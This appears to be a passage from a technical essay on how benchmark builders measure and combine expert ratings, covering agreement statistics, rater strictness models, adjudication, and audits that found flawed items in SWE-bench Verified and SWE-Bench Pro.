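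OpenAI's larger sample of 1,699 items gives a much clearer result. The margin of error on the alpha for prompts is only about ±0.04, so the low value isn't due to chance in which items were sampled.

Some statistical software calculates confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa incorrectly. Gwet shows in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the widely used variance formula isn't valid for these intervals, although packages including SPSS had built it in. A small p-value can't replace the interval, because it shows only that the raters probably agreed more than chance would predict, which is a very low standard for experts.

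### One rater and a panel

Kappa and alpha describe the agreement between individual raters, but builders usually act on a panel's combined verdict. They therefore need to know how well one panel's verdicts would match those of another panel of similar experts. James cites Wong and Paritosh's framework for measuring this, called *k*-rater reliability.

If the builders average the ratings, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the answer. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook uses it to show how a longer test becomes more reliable, and it works the same way for extra raters:

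reliability of *k* raters = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of one rater. With three raters, OpenAI's 0.41 for tests becomes 0.68, and the 0.21 or 0.24 for prompts becomes 0.44 or 0.49. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so it overestimates reliability if they tend to make the same mistakes.

OpenAI used the any-flag rule instead of averaging the ratings, and a panel's reliability depends on such choices. On a benchmark where 10% of the items are flawed, two of the same invented experts working alone have a kappa of 0.31. Two panels of three that each decide by majority have a kappa of 0.67. But if each panel follows the any-flag rule, their kappa is only 0.21, lower than for single experts, because a false alarm from any one member removes a sound item.

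Many real prompts are probably slightly unclear rather than simply flawed or sound, and some developers will mind more than others. A more realistic model gives each prompt its own probability of getting a flag, drawn from a continuous range (a beta distribution). With an alpha of 0.24 and a flag rate of 19%, the model closely matches OpenAI's results, in which about 62% of the prompts got no flags and 3.6% got three.

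According to this model, a second panel of three developers using the any-flag rule would have made the same decision as the first on about 71% of the prompts, for a kappa of 0.40. It would have removed only about 63% of the prompts that the first panel removed. A majority rule wouldn't have been more reliable, with a kappa of 0.36. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that the choice of developers strongly affected which prompts passed OpenAI's screening.

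### What two high published figures support

Gao, Xuan and colleagues (2025) introduce *LaoBench*, a benchmark of more than 17,000 items in Lao, most of them multiple-choice questions with four options. To estimate reliability, they sampled 500 items and had three annotators independently choose the correct answer to each. They reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 without an interval.

An uneven spread of correct answers is unlikely to distort the kappa of 0.87. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four options, chance agreement is 25%, and this kappa means any two annotators agreed on about 90% of the questions. If the 500 questions are a random sample, the confidence interval is roughly 0.84 to 0.90. The annotators also had to answer the questions, which is a stronger test than asking them whether the questions look fair. The result is therefore good evidence that people who know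 the subject agree on the answers to most of the questions.

It also implies that on about one question in seven, at least one annotator chose a different answer from the others. Some of those annotators probably made mistakes, but some may have found a second defensible answer. These 70 or so questions are the most useful product of the exercise, but someone would have to read them to tell which happened, because kappa doesn't distinguish mistakes from defensible answers.

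The kappa also doesn't show that the answer key is right, because it compares the annotators only with each other. Better evidence comes from a separate test in which three Lao experts answered the multiple-choice questions and scored above 97% in every subject. That is higher than the accuracy of about 95% that a kappa of 0.87 implies for each annotator, if the three made independent mistakes. The experts may have been better informed than the annotators, or the team may have repaired some questions in between.

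Together, the two results support the answer keys of the multiple-choice questions, but they don't cover the rest of the benchmark. The main public set has 7,000 items, of which 2,000 are translation tasks with a reference translation instead of a correct option. Another public set has 500 open-ended prompts. A kappa for choosing the correct answer can't show whether the reference translations are good or the open-ended prompts are clear.

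Tian, Si and colleagues (2025) report a similar figure for *CrossCheck-Bench*, a benchmark of almost 15,000 questions that test whether AI models notice contradictions between images and text, such as a luxury brand's logo on a suspiciously cheap product. Two annotators agreed on 92.6% of a stratified 10% sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Because the sample has nearly 1,500 items, the margin of error on kappa is only about 0.02.

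Tian and colleagues don't say what the annotators were labelling. They could have been answering the questions, assigning each one to a difficulty level, or deciding whether it was fit to use. The paper reports 92.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.88, which together imply chance agreement of (0.926 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88), or about 38%. That makes it unlikely that the annotators were judging fitness for use. In a separate check, reviewers flagged 12% of the items for revision. If the two annotators had flagged items at about that rate, chance agreement would have been 79%, and 92.6% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.65.

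A chance agreement of 38% would fit answers to an even mix of the benchmark's yes/no and four-option questions. It would also fit ratings on the benchmark's three difficulty levels, if the annotators used some levels more than others. The kappa is good evidence that two trained people reach the same answers if it was calculated from their answers. If it was calculated from difficulty ratings, it shows that they agree about how hard the questions are, which has no bearing on whether the answers are right.

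Even if the annotators were answering the questions, a single kappa of 0.88 for all 15 tasks can hide weak agreement on some of them. Human experts averaged 95.2% on the whole benchmark, but only 82.1% on a task that asks whether a seller in a video is hiding a product's brand. Agreement on that task may be well below 0.88, and a separate kappa for each task would show whether it is.

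## Handling raters who are stricter than others

Two experts can see the same faults in an item and still rate it differently because one is more lenient about them. Strictness is a rater's tendency to give worse ratings than other raters would give to the same items. Psychometricians, who study tests and how people mark them, call it rater severity. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, counts a difference in strictness like any other disagreement. But benchmark builders can often correct for a rater's strictness, whereas a careless rater needs replacing or retraining.

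### How strictness hides in agreement figures

Suppose rater A flags 10 of 100 items, and rater B flags the same 10 plus 20 more. They agree on 80 items, but their kappa is only 0.41, the highest value possible given how many items each of them flags. They may rank the items in exactly the same order and differ only in their threshold for flagging.

Raters C and D each flag 20 items but have only 10 in common. They also agree on 80 items, and their kappa is about the same.

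| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10 | 10 |
| Only the first rater flags | 0 | 10 |
| Only the second rater flags | 20 | 10 |
| Both pass | 70 | 70 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.38 |

A and B could settle their differences by agreeing on how bad a fault has to be to count. That wouldn't help C and D, who disagree about which items are worse. Builders can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the same rater is stricter in most of the disagreements.

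Strictness can distort agreement on an ordered scale even more. Suppose A gives 40 items a 0, 40 items a 1 and 20 items a 2 on OpenAI's scale from 0 to 3, and B always rates one level higher. Their ratings correlate perfectly but never match, so their kappa is −0.32, worse than chance. With OpenAI's cutoff of 2, A would drop 20 items and B would drop 60. Subtracting one level from each of B's ratings would make them agree on every item.

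Real raters are rarely this consistent, but builders can look for the pattern by reporting each rater's flag rate. The comparison is fair only if the raters received similar items, ideally assigned at random, and it requires many ratings. If OpenAI's 93 developers shared the work evenly, each rated about 55 items. About 39% of their ratings of tests were flags, so a developer of ordinary strictness could have flagged anywhere from 26% to 52% by chance, and only large differences in strictness would stand out.

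### Rules for combining the ratings

The effect of a strict rater depends on how the builders combine several ratings into one decision. In the table below, three raters independently judge 1,000 items, 200 of which are flawed. Each rater flags 70% of the flawed items and 20% of the sound ones.

| Rule | Sound items dropped | Flawed items missed | Items left | Flaw rate among items left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
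| One rater decides | 20% | 30% | 700 | 8.6% |
| Any-flag rule | 48.8% | 2.7% | 415 | 1.3% |
| Majority rule | 10.4% | 21.6% | 760 | 5.7% |
| Drop only if all three flag | 0.8% | 65.7% | 925 | 14.2% |

The any-flag rule leaves the fewest flawed items in the benchmark but discards almost half of the good ones. The majority rule keeps most of the good items, but it also keeps about eight times as many flawed items as the any-flag rule does.

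When three raters decide whether to keep or drop an item, the median rating gives the same result as a majority vote, because the median reaches 2 only if at least two raters gave a 2 or 3. The median is useful when the builders want to keep the four levels and all three raters chose different levels. SPICE, the tool from Oliva and colleagues, uses the median when its three runs produce no majority. An average is riskier because one lenient rater could keep an item in the benchmark that the other two had flagged. For example, ratings of 0, 2 and 2 average 1.3, which is below 2.

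Under the any-flag rule, one very strict rater can get an item dropped. Suppose one of the three raters flags 60% of sound items and 95% of flawed ones. The rule then drops 74.4% of the sound items this panel sees, and more than half of those were flagged only by the strict rater. The strict rater also makes the majority rule drop more sound items, but its total is only 23.2%. If ten of OpenAI's 93 developers had been this strict, and OpenAI had formed the panels at random, about 29% of the items would have had at least one of these strict raters on the panel.

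OpenAI used the any-flag rule, taking the worst of the three ratings on each question, because raters can easily overlook a problem and the problems themselves can be ambiguous. This makes sense if missed flaws are the main worry. If one developer notices that a test requires a function name that isn't in the issue, two colleagues who missed it shouldn't outvote that developer. The argument is weaker for unclear prompts, where a lone flag may reflect a stricter standard.

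A majority rule applied to the same ratings would have flagged about 38% of the items for unfair tests instead of 61.1%, and 12% to 14% for unclear prompts instead of 38.3%.

The any-flag rule also removes more items as builders add raters. With five of the ordinary raters from the table, it would drop 67% of the sound items. A majority of five would drop 6% and miss 16% of the flawed items, so under the majority rule, extra raters reduce both kinds of error. Builders who use the any-flag rule therefore can't compare their removal rate with that of a project with a different number of raters. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which had two raters per item and an internal quality team of 14 engineers, kept 66% of its 2,456 candidates (1,632), while OpenAI's rule kept 32%. Some of that gap may come from better items, but some probably comes from the procedure.

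### Adjudication

Builders can also send disputed items to another judge. Oliva and colleagues write that OpenAI used a moderator to resolve disagreements. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a moderator, and under its rule a single flag is enough to remove an item, so a moderator would have nothing to decide.

The discrepancy affects some of Oliva and colleagues' figures. They estimate that OpenAI's project took 2,265 hours, assuming four people spent 20 minutes each on every item. With three people, that estimate falls to 1,699 hours, and their estimate of $100,000 to rate 1,000 items falls to $75,000. SPICE's match rates also don't show how well it reproduces OpenAI's stricter decisions, because Oliva and colleagues compared it with majority verdicts, partly to avoid bias from the supposed moderator.

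Adjudication helps only if the adjudicator is better than the raters. Suppose the three ordinary raters from the table judge the 1,000 items, and an adjudicator decides every item on which they split. If the adjudicator makes mistakes as often as the raters do, adjudication does exactly as well as majority rule, dropping 10.4% of sound items and missing 21.6% of flawed ones. If the adjudicator catches 90% of flawed items and wrongly drops only 10% of sound ones, those figures fall to 5.6% and 9%. That's a large improvement, but the adjudicator has to review 510 items.

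An adjudicator can be more accurate than the first raters, for example because they have more time or can read the raters' written explanations, but seniority alone doesn't guarantee it. Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested adjudication on chatbot answers to medical questions in *Beyond Majority Vote*. The first raters were a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers, who marked whether each section of an answer contained a factual error. Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 suspicious sections to medical experts and to fact-checkers. The first raters had disagreed on 402 of these sections, and only an AI model had flagged another 389.

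The adjudicators found far more errors than the first raters had. In 70% of the comparisons with medical experts, the expert saw an error where the first rater had seen none. The reverse happened in under 3%. This supports OpenAI's view that people easily miss problems. It also shows a weakness in adjudicating only the items on which raters disagreed, because doing so would have skipped the sections where only the AI model flagged a problem.

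But the adjudicators, who were medical experts, may also have been too strict. By the study's counts, they saw an error in 84% of the sections that a first rater had flagged and in the same share of those that a first rater had passed. Among these suspicious sections, then, the first rater's opinion didn't predict the adjudicator's. Either the first raters were very poor at spotting these errors, or the adjudicators were inclined to find fault with almost anything sent to them. The study's data can't show which is true, because the adjudicators received only sections that someone had already suspected.

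Adjudicators also often disagreed with each other. Pairs of medical experts gave the same verdict on 81% of the sections they both saw, and pairs of fact-checkers on 67%. Cecil and Freedman conclude that adjudicated labels are another perspective and not a final truth. Builders who use an adjudicator should have a second one judge a random subset of the disputed items, and should also include some items that every rater passed.

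### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards have a long history of correcting for strict markers with statistics. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of each piece of work and the strictness of each rater at the same time. In the version that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply to AI outputs, the model is:

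log(*P*<sub>*k*</sub> / *P*<sub>*k*−1</sub>) = *θ* − *δ* − *ρ* − *τ*<sub>*k*</sub>

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a piece of work the rating *k* and not the one just below it, where a higher rating means better work. There are four terms on the right:

- *θ* is the quality of the work, which is what the builders want to know.
- *δ* is the difficulty of the criterion. If summaries tend to score worse on coverage than on accuracy, coverage has a higher *δ*.
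- *ρ* is the rater's strictness.
- *τ*<sub>*k*</sub> is the threshold between the two ratings. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give every rater a separate set of thresholds, so the model can also detect people who avoid the ends of the scale.

With only two ratings, pass or flag, and one criterion, the log-odds of a pass reduce to *θ* − *ρ*, the item's quality minus the rater's strictness. If an item has a quality of 1, a lenient rater with a strictness of −1 will pass it 88% of the time, and a strict rater with a strictness of +1 will pass it 50% of the time. For an item with a quality of 3, the figures are 98% and 88%. A flag from the strict rater is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw than a flag from the lenient one, and the model accounts for this when estimating each item's quality.

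The thresholds can reveal a faulty scale that an agreement figure would miss. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate social media comments on a ten-question hate speech survey. The models' alpha on the violence question was fairly high, at 0.76, but the thresholds between the five answers were out of order, so a stronger answer didn't reliably mean a more hateful comment. The same check on OpenAI's ratings could show whether developers used levels 1 and 2 as distinct steps.

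### The overlap the model needs

The model can compare two raters only if their work is connected. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, explain this with a British clinical exam for doctors, in which two examiners watch each candidate together and mark independently. If examiner A marks alongside B, B alongside C, and C alongside D, the model can place all four on one scale, much as a chess ranking compares players who have never played each other. If E, F, G and H work only with each other in another city, nobody can tell whether that group is stricter or its candidates are weaker. One examiner who marks in both cities is only just enough to connect the groups.

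The connections between examiners can be fragile. McManus and colleagues had 142,030 marks from 1,259 examiners over nine rounds of the exam, and all the examiners were connected. When they used only two consecutive rounds, the examiners fell into 19 separate groups.

The same thing could happen with a benchmark. If 93 developers worked in 31 fixed groups of three, every item would have three ratings, but no one could compare strictness across groups. Builders can avoid this by mixing the groups or giving everyone a few items in common. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) discusses a rule of thumb that two separate tests need at least five raters and five tasks in common to be linked. The rule came with no justification, and Uto expects the number needed to depend on how much data is missing and how different the two groups are.

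The model also needs many ratings from each person to estimate their strictness precisely. In the clinical exam, examiners' strictness had a standard deviation of 0.33 on the model's scale. The standard error of an examiner's estimated strictness was 0.19 after marking 50 candidates and 0.09 after 200. OpenAI's developers rated about 55 items each, so their standard errors would be closer to 0.19.

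### What changes after the correction

In the clinical exam, correcting for strictness changed few results. Examiners accounted for 12% of the systematic variation in marks and candidates for 87%. With corrected marks, 95.9% of candidates would have had the same result, while 2.6% would have passed instead of failing and 1.5% would have failed instead of passing. But each candidate received 14 marks from ten examiners, so strict and lenient examiners largely cancelled out. They cancel out much less when a benchmark item has only three ratings.

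McManus and colleagues suggest that it may be better to pair strict examiners with lenient ones than to adjust the marks. Benchmark builders could balance their panels the same way once they know roughly how strict each rater is, and they wouldn't have to defend a statistical adjustment. Pairing would help most under a majority rule, because under the any-flag rule a lenient rater can't cancel a strict rater's flag.

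Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found larger changes in an AI evaluation. They reanalysed ratings of 639 news summaries, which 15 trained raters had scored from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models, human writers and a method that copies an article's first three sentences. Agreement between raters was modest, with weighted kappas from 0.31 to 0.50. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. Rater 10, one of the strict ones, also tended to stay near the middle of the scale.

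T5 had the highest raw average of the language models. After the correction, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that harsh raters, including rater 10, had scored the larger of these two models and pulled down its average.

The explanation is plausible, but the new ranking is weak evidence about which model was best. Many summaries had ratings from only one person. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate statistical model for each of the 19 sources, because a single model that included the source as a term couldn't be estimated. Each fit sets its own zero point, so the scores aren't comparable without a step to align them, and the paper doesn't describe one. They call their results a proof of concept. The results do show that rater effects could be large enough to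 change a ranking, so builders should check who rated what before they trust an average.

The standard model also assumes that a rater is equally strict throughout. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises this assumption because raters may treat some subjects more harshly than others or change as they work through a series. In the study of summaries, a rater's estimated strictness varied from one source to another, though some of those estimates rest on few ratings. In the clinical exam, examiners' strictness in earlier and later rounds correlated at only 0.46. The correlation rose to 0.60 for those who had marked at least 200 candidates, so imprecise measurement probably explains much of the apparent change.

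### Estimating each rater's error rates

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model that estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. They designed it to work out patients' true answers from recorded ones, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. For pass-or-flag ratings, each rater has two error rates: the share of flawed items they miss and the share of sound items they wrongly flag. Together, these rates can distinguish a rater who flags too much from one who is careless, which a single number for strictness can't do.

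If the builders knew these rates, they could calculate the probability that an item is flawed. Suppose that 20% of items are flawed, and that one rater flags an item while two ordinary raters pass it. The ordinary raters again catch 70% of flawed items and wrongly flag 20% of sound ones. The probability that the item is flawed depends heavily on who gave the flag:

| Rater who gave the only flag | Flawed items caught | Sound items wrongly flagged | Probability that the item is flawed |
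|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 95% | 60% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 70% | 20% | 11% |
| Rarely gives false alarms | 70% | 2% | 55% |

In all three cases, the majority rule would keep the item and the any-flag rule would drop it. Using the error rates, builders could keep it in the first two cases and look at it again in the third.

Nobody knows the error rates in advance, so a computer estimates them along with the labels. It can start by assuming that the majority verdict on every item is right, and calculate how often each rater departs from it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each item is flawed, giving more weight to the more accurate raters. It repeats both calculations with the updated numbers until they stop changing. This procedure doesn't always find the best solution, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* notes that it is hard to say in general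 how good the result will be.

The calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently for a given true label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains how the model uses this assumption to multiply the raters' probabilities. If two raters learned the same wrong rule, the model counts their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence. It may also treat a third rater who correctly disagrees with them as inaccurate.

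*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with majority voting for ranking AI systems, and with its own variant, which keeps the probabilities instead of turning them into firm labels. It repeatedly left out some of the raters and checked whether the ranking changed. On chatbot answers where raters were unanimous only 17% of the time, the variant gave the most stable rankings and majority voting the least. On abusive conversations where raters were unanimous 78% of the time, every method gave the same ranking. On a small set of medical summaries, the variant was slightly less stable than the simpler methods.

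Bonagiri and colleagues warn that the estimates can be unreliable when there are few ratings, which would be a problem for a project like OpenAI's. If a developer rates 55 items and 20% of them are flawed, the estimate of the share of flaws that person catches is based on about 11 items. For someone who catches 70%, the margin of error would be around 27 percentage points. Estimates that imprecise can pick out a few extreme raters for a closer look, but they aren't good enough to decide whether individual items are flawed.

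### Strictness that all the raters share

Neither model can correct for strictness that every rater shares. In the Rasch model, only the difference between quality and strictness affects the ratings. If every rater became one unit stricter and every item one unit better, the model would predict the same ratings. Software therefore has to fix a zero point, for example by setting one rater's strictness to zero, as Uto does. The other strictness estimates then show only how strict each rater is compared with that one.

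Raters in a group can share a standard that is substantially stricter than another group's. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in 2026, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspicious items, escalated their disagreements, and judged 249 items broken. Another review of the same items, by AI agents with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken. A better method of combining the five engineers' ratings wouldn't show which group had the better standard.

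Comparing the raters with an outside group can show whether the two differ in strictness, but not which is right. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the scores of 70 comments at values derived from human ratings, then estimated how strict 33 AI models were on that human scale. The more capable models tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful.

A more direct check is to have the raters judge work already known to be good. The share they reject measures how strict they are, even if they all agree with each other.

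### METR's test with patches that projects had already accepted

METR used this kind of check in a 2026 study of whether AI patches that pass the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark are good enough for maintainers to merge into a project's code. Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn and one each from the Python tools Sphinx and pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 items.

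The maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier, and didn't tell the maintainers who had written which patch. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub much as they normally would, and either accepted it or requested changes. The projects' usual automatic checks wouldn't run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore the normal requirement that a patch come with new tests.

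The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, though they judged the average human patch to be 90% of the way to being acceptable. Many of the rejections were therefore probably about finishing touches, on which maintainers may differ. Without the human patches for comparison, METR might have blamed the AI models for every AI patch the maintainers rejected.

To correct for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with an acceptance rate of 34% would therefore score 50%. The test results needed no correction, because all the human patches pass the benchmark's tests.

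After this correction, the models' scores were on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 34.9 points lower without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the items, and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. The corrected figures imply that maintainers would reject about four in ten of the patches that pass the tests, whereas METR concludes that they would reject roughly half.

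The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Claude models. METR also calculated the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

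METR ran several checks on the main result. The maintainers didn't become harsher or more lenient as they saw more patches for the same issue. The gap was similar when METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR had also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. In a small check of failing patches for 27 issues, that assumption was wrong for only one issue.

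METR calculated its error margins as if the 68% were exact, so they understate the uncertainty in the correction. With 47 patches, the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Using those two values instead of 68% would give a gap of about 15 or 29 points. The maintainers' standard is clearly higher than the tests', but the size of the difference is uncertain.

The small number of maintainers adds uncertainty. The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, and nobody reviewed patches from more than one project. This is the same problem as with examiners in separate cities. The pytest maintainer may have been unusually hard on AI code, or the models may have done worse work on pytest.

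The human patches may also have been an imperfect baseline. A maintainer could have recognised some of them, which would make 68% too high. The projects' standards may also have risen since they merged the patches, so some rejections may reflect newer rules rather than a strict reviewer. The AI models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise a patch after feedback, so METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. METR also found what it considers weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests. The difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only the models that had been the best available at their release.

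Dividing by 68% also assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch. To test this, METR would have needed to include some patches with known faults, because known-good patches only show how often raters reject work they should accept.

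## What later audits found in benchmarks that experts had approved

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the items, OpenAI had engineers re-examine items that its raters had approved in 2024.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 items that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each item independently, and another team re-checked every problem they flagged. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that 59.4% of the 138 items had material flaws in their tests or prompts. Its percentages correspond to these numbers of items:

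| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited items | Number of items | Share of all 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Wide tests | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

In django-14725, for example, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for. A developer who added the same feature under another name would fail the tests, yet all three raters approved the item in 2024.

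The 138 audited items were a targeted sample, so the 59% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the engineers were right, at least 82 of the 500 items (about 16%) are flawed. Nobody audited the other 362. None of those can be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently, but some may have narrow tests whose hidden requirement o3 happened to meet. Low-coverage tests are also most likely to be in this group. If 5% of the 362 were flawed, the total would be about 100 items (20%).

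If no model could pass the 82 flawed items, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen the solutions in training.

### Why Epoch AI and METR found fewer flaws

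In June 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated for Epoch AI that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. Five leading entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard had all failed the same 85 items. Brand and Denain checked 40 of these for unclear prompts and overly restrictive tests, and judged 14 (35%) flawed. If that rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is flawed. Including the items that only one or two entries had solved raises the estimate to 10%.

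The 10% estimate implies about 50 flawed items, so Brand and Denain must have applied their 35% flaw rate to roughly 140 items, almost exactly as many as OpenAI audited. The gap between 10% and 16% therefore comes from the different flaw rates the two teams found, 35% and 59.4%. The 5% estimate is lower mainly because it covers only the items that every entry failed. Brand and Denain also chose it to allow for a looser definition of a flaw.

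Brand and Denain found a lower rate of flawed items than OpenAI did (35% versus 59.4%), which is surprising because they had reasons to find a higher one. All five entries had failed the items Brand and Denain reviewed, whereas o3 may have solved some of OpenAI's items in most of its 64 runs. Brand and Denain were also deliberately strict. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since 14 flawed items out of 40 gives a 95% interval of about 22% to 50%.

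A more likely explanation is that OpenAI's engineers checked each item more thoroughly. At least six people reviewed each item, and if any of them flagged it, it was checked again. Six people are more likely than one or two to notice that a test imports a function the prompt never mentions. OpenAI's engineers may also have applied a stricter criterion in practice. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings but not its label for each item. Outsiders therefore can't check whether Brand and Denain's 14 items are among OpenAI's 82, or read the items on which the two teams differed.

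METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the study in which project maintainers reviewed AI patches, gives an even lower figure. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 items. They found a valid patch for only one of the 27 items, or 3.7%.

METR's result supports its assumption that the tests rarely reject patches maintainers would merge, but it is weak evidence about how many tests are unfair. A narrow test shows up in this check only if a model has written an otherwise acceptable patch, since a bad patch deserves to fail even if the test is unfair. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had once merged, so they may have rejected some valid AI patches. The sample is small too, and one item in 27 gives an interval of about 1% to 18%.

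### How flawed items got past three raters

The any-flag rule should have caught nearly all the flawed items. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,699 items that OpenAI's developers rated in 2024 were flawed, and each rater independently missed 30% of them. All three raters would miss 2.7% of the flawed items (0.3³), or about 27. OpenAI later found at least 82 flawed items among the 500 it had kept. About 540 items had passed the screening, so if the 40 or so that OpenAI left out were flawed at the same rate, roughly 89 flawed items survived.

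Each rater may have missed more than 30% of the flaws. If each had independently missed 45%, about 91 flawed items would have survived review. Or the raters may have missed the same flaws, so the second and third caught few that the first had missed. We can't tell which happened from the number of surviving items.

In the 2024 ratings, raters agreed too often on the obvious cases for a high miss rate alone to explain the flawed items that survived review. All three raters flagged the tests of about 19% of the items. If each rater had independently missed 45% of the flawed items, all three would have flagged only about 17% of those (0.55³), and an even smaller share of the sound items. The overall share flagged by all three therefore couldn't have reached 19% even if every one of the 1,699 items had been flawed.

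The ratings make more sense if some flaws are much harder to see than others. In an invented example, 900 of the 1,000 flawed items have fairly plain flaws, which each rater misses 30% of the time. The other 100 have subtle flaws, which each rater misses 87% of the time. All three raters would miss about 90 items, 24 with plain flaws and 66 with subtle ones. All three would flag about 310 items, or 18%, which is close to the real figure. A fairly small group of flaws that almost everyone misses would be enough to explain what OpenAI found.

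Raters had several reasons to miss the same flaws. They had all seen the developer's patch and trained on the same 50 labelled items, and many were probably used to tests that check exact error messages.

The standard may also have changed between the two reviews. In 2024, a rater who noticed a narrow test could give it a 1, the level for tests that reject only unusual solutions, and the item would stay in the benchmark. In 2026, an engineer might have judged the same flaw to be material. In that case, the raters saw the problem but considered it less serious. OpenAI released the 2024 ratings with the raters' reasons, so anyone can check this for the three flawed items it named in 2026, but it hasn't published the labels needed to check the other 79.

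By 2026, OpenAI also had better evidence of which items to recheck. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the approved items and failed about 334, so at most a quarter of its failures were on the 82 flawed items. o3 had trouble with only 138 items, and more than half of those were flawed. As models improve, their failures become a better guide to which items need rechecking, and builders can repeat this check whenever a stronger model appears.

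### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer coding tasks from public and private repositories. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in July and withdrew the recommendation.

The public part of SWE-Bench Pro has 731 items, and the best score on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 items. Panels of five engineers judged 249 of these broken (34.1% of the 731). In a separate review, AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken (27.4%). OpenAI estimated from these results that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

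OpenAI sorted the problems into four types: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts. It had previously called the first two narrow and wide tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project in which the prompt asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

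The 30% for SWE-Bench Pro can't be compared directly with the 16% for SWE-bench Verified. The Verified audit covered only items that o3 had trouble with, so it was likely to miss low-coverage tests, which the SWE-Bench Pro filter also checked for.

People reviewed only the items the filter flagged, so the estimate leaves out any broken items among the 445 others. If 5% of those 445 were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 271, or 37% of the benchmark.

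But 249 may be too high. OpenAI reports that "not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 items. The filter may have made very few mistakes, or the engineers may have come to expect a flaw in every item. OpenAI could have tested this by mixing in a random sample of unflagged items, which would also have let it estimate how many of the other 445 are broken. OpenAI also doesn't explain why 37 of the 286 items were not ultimately judged broken, given those labels. The reason may be that the engineers also rated severity or that they escalated disagreements.

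OpenAI also reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with the categories the agents had flagged in 74% of cases. This figure measures agreement about the type of flaw, not whether an item is broken. The engineers could choose several labels for one item, which makes a match more likely. Someone who picked two of the four types at random would include the agents' choice half the time. The published totals show only that the two reviews agreed on whether an item was broken for somewhere between 57% and 83% of the 286 items.

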